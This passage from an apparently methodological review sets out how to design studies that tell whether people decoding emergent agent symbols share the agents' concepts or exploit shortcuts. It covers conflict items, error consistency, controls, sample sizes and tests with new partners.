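Accuracy varied more by tangram than by reader. The newcomers also did better when a description resembled those that other groups had given. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the newcomers mostly relied on associations English speakers already share, rather than working out a group's private convention. People who decode machine symbols may likewise succeed when a symbol's use happens to match an association they already have.

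In another experiment, 196 newcomers each read all the messages from one of ten games that the researchers had chosen for their unusual nicknames. Reading the messages in their original order roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice, compared with reading them in random order. Taking part in the game multiplied the odds by a further 4.4, although some of that advantage could come from greater effort. A person who does worse than a trained receiver may likewise have missed the history that the two agents share.

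Carmeli and colleagues tested machine outsiders on a concise code that GPT-4o had devised. Receivers that didn't know about the code scored about 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags than those that did, but 30 to 40 points lower on computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. How much an outsider can guess therefore depends on the pictures as well as the code, and a good score on flags doesn't guarantee a good score on other pictures.

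### Guessing as part of communication

One could object that this treats a normal human skill as a kind of cheating. People constantly work out what someone means from the available options. If a guest points vaguely at a table and asks for "the thing for the wine", the host passes the corkscrew without wondering whether they share a concept. Zhou and Firestone defend their participants similarly, noting that labels and context are known to help people recognise unclear objects, and that the machine, too, only picks the best label from a fixed list.

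This is a good point for practical purposes. If a person only ever has to choose between a few very different options, a code that lets them choose correctly is useful, whatever rule the sender follows. They don't need to tell a volcano from a table lamp, for example, if a table lamp is never one of the options.

The benefit depends on the options that arise in use, which may be harder to choose between than those in the test. Having few options doesn't help much when all of them look plausible. Zhou and Firestone give the example of someone who suspects that a speed-limit sign has been tampered with and has only a few possible numbers to consider. They compare this to their experiment with altered digits, but average agreement there was only 16%, against a chance level of 11%.

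A person guessing what another person means also gets help that a trained sender doesn't provide. In the models of conversation that Boyce and colleagues describe, speakers choose their words by considering how a listener will interpret them, and listeners take that into account. The guest says "the thing for the wine" because the host will probably understand it. A sender trained only with another network has adapted to that network's interpretations, so a human participant has to do all the adjusting.

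## Designing a study that can tell shared concepts from shortcuts

None of the three decoding studies used test pictures chosen to distinguish the rule people had in mind from other rules the sender might follow. Methods for doing this exist, mostly in research that compares human vision with neural networks, and an experimenter could combine them in a single study of emergent symbols.

### Writing down the rival rules

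Suppose that participants read symbol 7 as "dog", and that most of the dogs in the picture collection are indoors. The experimenter starts by listing other rules that would explain the same choices. The sender might be using 7 for anything indoors, for the darker of the two pictures (indoor photographs are often darker) or for any animal. Each rule implies a choice for every pair of pictures:

| Pair shown with symbol 7 | "Dog" | "Indoors" | "Darker" | "Animal" |
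|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a dim sofa; car in a sunny street | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Dog on a sunny beach; dim, empty living room | Dog | Room | Room | Dog |
| Dog on a beach at dusk; bright, empty kitchen | Dog | Kitchen | Dog | Dog |
| Dog on a sofa; cat on the same sofa | Dog | Either | Either | Either |

The top pair, typical of an ordinary test, can't distinguish the rules because they all lead to the dog. The sunny beach separates "dog" from "indoors" and "darker", but only the cat on the sofa separates "dog" from "animal".

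The experimenter should write the list before collecting any answers, because people can nearly always find some rule that fits a finished set of data. This also partly addresses Firestone's complaint about hand-picked alternatives in the volcano experiment. The list will never be complete, though. If people and agents choose the dog in all four pairs, the experimenter has ruled out three rivals, but there could be another that nobody thought of.

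### Choosing pictures on which the rules disagree

Ordinary pictures rarely show which rule a network uses to classify them, because different rules usually give the same answer. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. This network would agree with people on most pictures. Golan and colleagues therefore generated images that two networks classified differently, such as a shape that one took for a 7 and the other for a 3. Whatever a person answers, the answer disagrees with at least one of the networks and counts as evidence against it.

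In one study, 30 people saw 720 images on which digit classifiers disagreed, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Many of the images that divided two standard classifiers looked like no digit at all, which counted against both networks. A decoding study can allow for this outcome by letting participants answer, on some trials, that neither picture fits the symbol.

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) shows how much the choice of items can matter. It compared six networks as models of how different people find two faces. With pairs of faces chosen randomly or sampled more systematically, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others. With pairs chosen because the networks' predictions differed, one network was clearly better than the rest, and a second set of such pairs gave the same result. The paper treats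 scores on these pairs as a way to compare models, not as an absolute measure of quality. The same caution applies to symbols, because items that the rules interpret differently may be rare in normal use. Accuracy on them therefore doesn't indicate how often people would misread the code in practice.

For symbol 7, the experimenter needs two special sets of items:

- **Decorrelated items** come from a collection with equal numbers of dogs indoors, dogs outdoors, other things indoors and other things outdoors. The setting then gives no clue to whether there is a dog.
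- **Conflict items** always pair a dog outdoors with an indoor scene that has no dog in it, so "dog" and "indoors" lead to opposite choices.

As with the symbol that tracked water, people who misread "indoors" and "outdoors" as "dog" and "no dog" will score about 50% on decorrelated pairs that each contain one dog, and close to 0% on the conflict items. Unedited photographs are best for both sets. If the experimenter has to paste dogs onto new backgrounds, the dogs in the ordinary items need to be pasted too, as in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, so that editing flaws can't explain a drop in scores.

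#### Patterns across four kinds of test

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, used a similar design to find out which features people and networks had learned. They taught both to sort artificial figures into five categories. In the main experiments, each category had its own shape and also a second feature, such as a segment of a particular colour. New figures then tested the features together, in conflict and separately. Each way of sorting the figures should leave a different pattern, where accuracy on conflict items means choosing the category that matches the shape:

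| What the learner relies on | Both features | Conflict | Shape only | Second feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| Second feature | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

People mostly went by shape, even when the second feature predicted the category more reliably. The networks relied mostly on the second feature, and more so as it became more predictive. When the researchers removed the useful shapes, people still failed to learn some clearly visible features, even after being told what kind of feature to look for.

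When a study teaches symbols by example, participants may learn what they notice rather than what the sender is tracking. If they see ten pictures that go with symbol 7, they may decide it means "dog" because they notice the dogs, even if the sender uses it for "indoors". One way to check for this is to teach other participants a handmade code in which 7 does mean "indoors" and give them the same test. If they also read 7 as "dog", the examples don't give people a fair chance to discover the sender's rule.

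### Removing one feature at a time

A forced choice between two features shows which one a person or network favours when they conflict, but not how much the person or network depends on each. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of a well-known experiment that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so the networks had more of it to respond to. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

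Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed pictures to reduce texture, and turned them grey to remove colour. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they reduced texture, but only 28% when they shuffled a six-by-six grid. Twenty people kept 76% of theirs on the same shuffling test. The earlier experiment had suggested that such networks depend mainly on texture, but these results suggest that they depend mainly on small pieces of shape.

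An experimenter could paint the dog out of a picture, blank out the room or remove the colour, and record whether the sender still uses symbol 7. If it still sends 7 after the dog is removed, "dog" is probably the wrong reading. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because it may happen only because the altered pictures look unlike the network's training pictures. It helps to compare several alterations that change the picture by a similar amount.

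### Running people and agents on the same items

The experimenter should test the sender before testing people, because it takes very little effort to run the sender on thousands of pictures and record when it uses symbol 7. If it sends 7 for empty living rooms but not for dogs on beaches, 7 does not mean "dog". If the sender also sees the distractor, the experimenter must test it on the exact pairs that participants will see, because its choice of symbol may depend on the comparison.

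In the human test, the person and the trained receiver get the same symbol and the same candidates, so the experimenter can compare their choices item by item. Comparing average scores is not enough, since both could score 75% and make entirely different mistakes.

#### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of items on which two decision makers are both right or both wrong, and corrects this for the agreement expected by chance:

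κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the person is right with probability p₁, the receiver is right with probability p₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). κ is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated, 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails.

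For example, suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the receiver 80%, and they are both right or both wrong on 70% of the items. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, which is most of the observed 70%. So κ is only (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.21.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two decision makers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the share of trials on which one copies the other's result, with independent answers on the rest. Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. In the example, the person and the receiver could agree on at most 90% of the items, which would give a κ of 0.74.

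The limit on κ is severe when the receiver rarely errs. If the receiver is right 99% of the time and the person 70%, the agreement expected by chance is 69.6% and the highest possible agreement is 71%, so κ can't exceed 0.05, however similar their rules are. κ is always 0 if only one of them is perfect, and it is undefined if both are, because the formula divides by zero.

Many trained receivers are this accurate on ordinary pairs. Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. Adding candidates is one way to lower accuracy to that range. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, agents were right 94–97% of the time with two candidates but only 71–80% with ten.

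Klein and colleagues also recommend at least 1,000 trials for each decision maker and bootstrapped confidence intervals, which are calculated by recomputing κ on many random resamples of the trials. With 400 trials, a 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide.

Two decision makers can have a high κ but work differently. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that take different steps but always produce the same list. People and agents may also fail on the same items only because those pictures are blurry. In the earlier example, where the symbol tracks water and people read it as "dolphin", κ is about 0.42 on ordinary pairs and −0.09 on reversed pairs, so experimenters should calculate it separately for each set of items.

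The κ between two people is a useful baseline for judging the κ between a person and a network. In one experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, κ averaged 0.33 between people and about 0.07 between people and either of two networks. That experiment used the hybrid pictures of shape and texture that Burgert and colleagues criticise. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later, larger comparison and found that people still agreed more with each other than with any network, but the differences between networks were mostly too uncertain to rank them.

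### Controls

The experimenter also needs to know what participants would score without understanding the sender's rule. Several cheap controls help with this:

- **No symbol.** Some participants see only the candidates and guess which one is the target. If they beat chance, something in the pictures gives the target away, perhaps because the targets tend to be sharper.
- **Shuffled symbols.** Each symbol appears as often as before, but with randomly chosen targets. Ben Zion and colleagues used this kind of baseline for agents' messages. If participants still beat chance, their success doesn't come from the link between symbol and picture.
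- **A simple reader.** A small program sees the same examples as the participants, calculates the average colour and brightness of the pictures for each symbol, and picks the closest candidate. If it does as well as people, their accuracy is no evidence that they recognised objects the sender was referring to. A second program that knows only broad categories provides the baseline for a coarse code.
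- **An untrained sender.** In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, agents that had never trained on the game scored 54% with two candidates and 14% with ten, slightly above chance in both cases. A network with random weights still tends to treat similar pictures alike, so its code may carry some information.
- **Ordinary English.** Descriptions of the same targets provide a realistic ceiling, as in the flag study.

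The agents should also take the noise test, which people can skip.

### Testing new categories

Many shortcuts also work on new photographs of familiar things, so the study needs to include kinds of things that appeared in neither the agents' game nor the participants' examples. For symbol 7, these could be wolves, foxes and toy dogs, each in several settings.

Participants should predict what the sender will do, because there is no right answer to whether symbol 7 covers wolves. The experimenter shows them a picture of a wolf, asks whether the sender would use 7 for it, and then runs the sender on the same picture. If the sender rarely uses 7, someone who always answers "no" will usually be right, so this score also needs a correction for chance.

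The agents' success with one another doesn't show whether they rely on shared concepts or shortcuts. Some of Dessì and colleagues' agents did well on new kinds of object with a code that depended on exact image details. A kind of object, such as a wolf, may also be new only to the game if the agents' vision network was pretrained on many images of wolves.

### How many items the study needs

Suppose people score 70% on ordinary items, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a fall to 50% on decorrelated ones. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. The number of independent trials for each set of items is then approximately

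n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 7.85 reflects the chosen standards. For 70% and 50%, this gives 7.85 × 0.46/0.04, or about 90 trials per set.

Trials are seldom independent, however, because a pair that one person finds easy will probably be easy for others too. With m ratings per item and a correlation of r between ratings of the same item, the experimenter needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many ratings. For ten ratings per item and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 90 trials become about 334 ratings, or 34 items in each set. The experimenter should check the assumed correlation of 0.3 in a pilot study.

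Adding items helps more than adding raters. With 100 ratings per item, the study would still need 28 items in each set. Smaller falls are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 131 items with ten ratings each.

The same calculation limits what the experimenter can conclude if accuracy doesn't fall. With 34 items and ten ratings each, the margin of error on the difference between two scores near 70% is about 13 percentage points, so equal scores would be compatible with a real fall of 10 points.

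Answers from the same person are also related, which the formula ignores. Giving everyone both sets of items reduces this problem, and the analysis should allow for differences between people as well as between items.

Adding items to a study does not address differences between senders, which were large in Tucker and colleagues' map study. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, how well messages about a picture translated in one training run was unrelated to how well messages about the same picture translated in another. A claim about a training method therefore needs several senders, with separate results for each. For every item, the published data should list the choice each rival rule implied, what people chose and what the receiver chose.

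### Testing with new partners

A person who reads one agent's messages correctly may still be unable to communicate with other agents, or even to send messages back to the same one. Kondylidis and colleagues found that their simulated pairs coordinated perfectly while often using signals in opposite ways, and they tested what prevents such mismatches.

They compared three arrangements. Each began with 10,000 rounds of training, followed by a change of partners and another 10,000 rounds. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs, and the maximum reward is 1:

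| Training | Reward after training | Rounds in which the sender would have acted like the receiver | Change of partners | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, and all of them meet | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, but two never meet | 0.99 | 50% | Those two start to meet | 0.71 |

The rewards after training are almost identical, so they don't reveal the mismatch. Training at least three agents and having every agent play with every other prevented it. A larger group was not enough by itself. When four agents trained in two groups and played only with members of the other group, agents in about half of the runs still relied on mismatched readings, and the final reward was 0.68. The same two conditions also worked in games with uneven rewards and in games with three states and three actions.

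Kondylidis and colleagues suggest checking newcomers with three agents that have trained in this way. Anyone who coordinates successfully with one of the three can be assumed to share their readings. This makes sense if the newcomer plays both roles, because the three agents send and read each signal in the same way. A newcomer who used opposite readings would fail in at least one role.

A human study could borrow both ideas. People who learned the code from agent A's messages would also read messages from agents B and C, which trained in the same group as A. They would then act as sender, choosing a symbol for a target while a trained agent picks the picture. Someone who reads symbol 7 as "dog" would send it for a dog on a beach, but an agent that treats 7 as "indoors" would pick the distractor if it showed an empty living room.

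It is unclear how far these results carry over to people, and Kondylidis and colleagues leave tests with humans to future work. Their agents never had to recognise a picture or extend a signal to a new case. They also took turns sending and receiving, whereas in many image games one network always sends and another always receives. People tend to expect a word to mean the same thing no matter who uses it.

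New partners do not expose shortcuts, either. Three agents that had all learned to go by the background would understand one another perfectly.

#### Baselines for separately trained agents

Pairing agents from separate training runs is a harder test, because they have never had to agree on a code. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained 25 pairs of simulated robots, each pair separately. In each pair, a flying robot saw which of four sectors contained the goal and could send one of four symbols at a time to a ground vehicle. The robots succeeded 98% of the time with their own partners but only 14% of the time with partners from other pairs.

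Some of this failure is trivial, since one pair's symbol 1 may mean the same thing as another pair's symbol 3. Chauhan and Bera therefore tried relabelling the symbols to match across pairs. The best relabelling recovered 17% of the lost performance, but a shuffled control, designed to destroy any real correspondence, recovered 9%, and the margins of error overlap slightly. A recovery above zero was therefore not evidence of a common code.

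Chauhan and Bera also trained a decoder to work out the sector from one pair's symbols. It was right 53.5% of the time for that pair and 41.6% for other pairs after relabelling. The 41.6% is above the 25% expected from random guessing among four sectors, but below the 44.5% that always naming the most common sector would have scored. In a human study, participants could also beat random guessing without understanding the symbols if some targets came up more often than others.

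### What each pattern of results supports

The claims in this table assume that the study has enough items to separate the patterns from noise. "High" means clearly above the controls.

| Observed pattern | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| People do no better than with shuffled symbols | People can't read the code from the clues they received. Their concepts may still match the agent's. |
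| People score high on ordinary items, but so does a simple colour or brightness reader | People can find the target. Their accuracy is no evidence of a shared concept of the object. |
| People score high on ordinary items and near chance on decorrelated items, while the trained receiver stays high | People's reading works only while the correlation holds, and the agents follow a different rule. |
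| People score high on ordinary items and well below chance on conflict items | People consistently follow a different rule from the sender. |
| People and the trained receiver both fall to chance on decorrelated items | The code works only on pictures like those in the original collection. The agents may have relied on the correlation, or the new pictures may be too unusual for their vision network. |
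| People score high on both ordinary and decorrelated items | The correlation that the experimenter removed doesn't explain the accuracy. Other rival rules remain possible, including a coarse code. |
| People also score high on conflict items, but near chance when the distractor is from the target's broad category | People and agent share a broad distinction, such as animals against objects. |
| People score high even with similar distractors, but can't predict the sender's symbols for new categories | People and agent agree on the kinds of thing tested, but people can't extend the rule as the agent does. |
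| People read the agent that supplied their examples, but not others from its group | People have learned how one agent uses the symbols. |
| People score high on all sets of items, on new categories and with new partners, and κ is about as high between people and agents as between people | People and agent share a concept, as far as the listed rival rules can show. |
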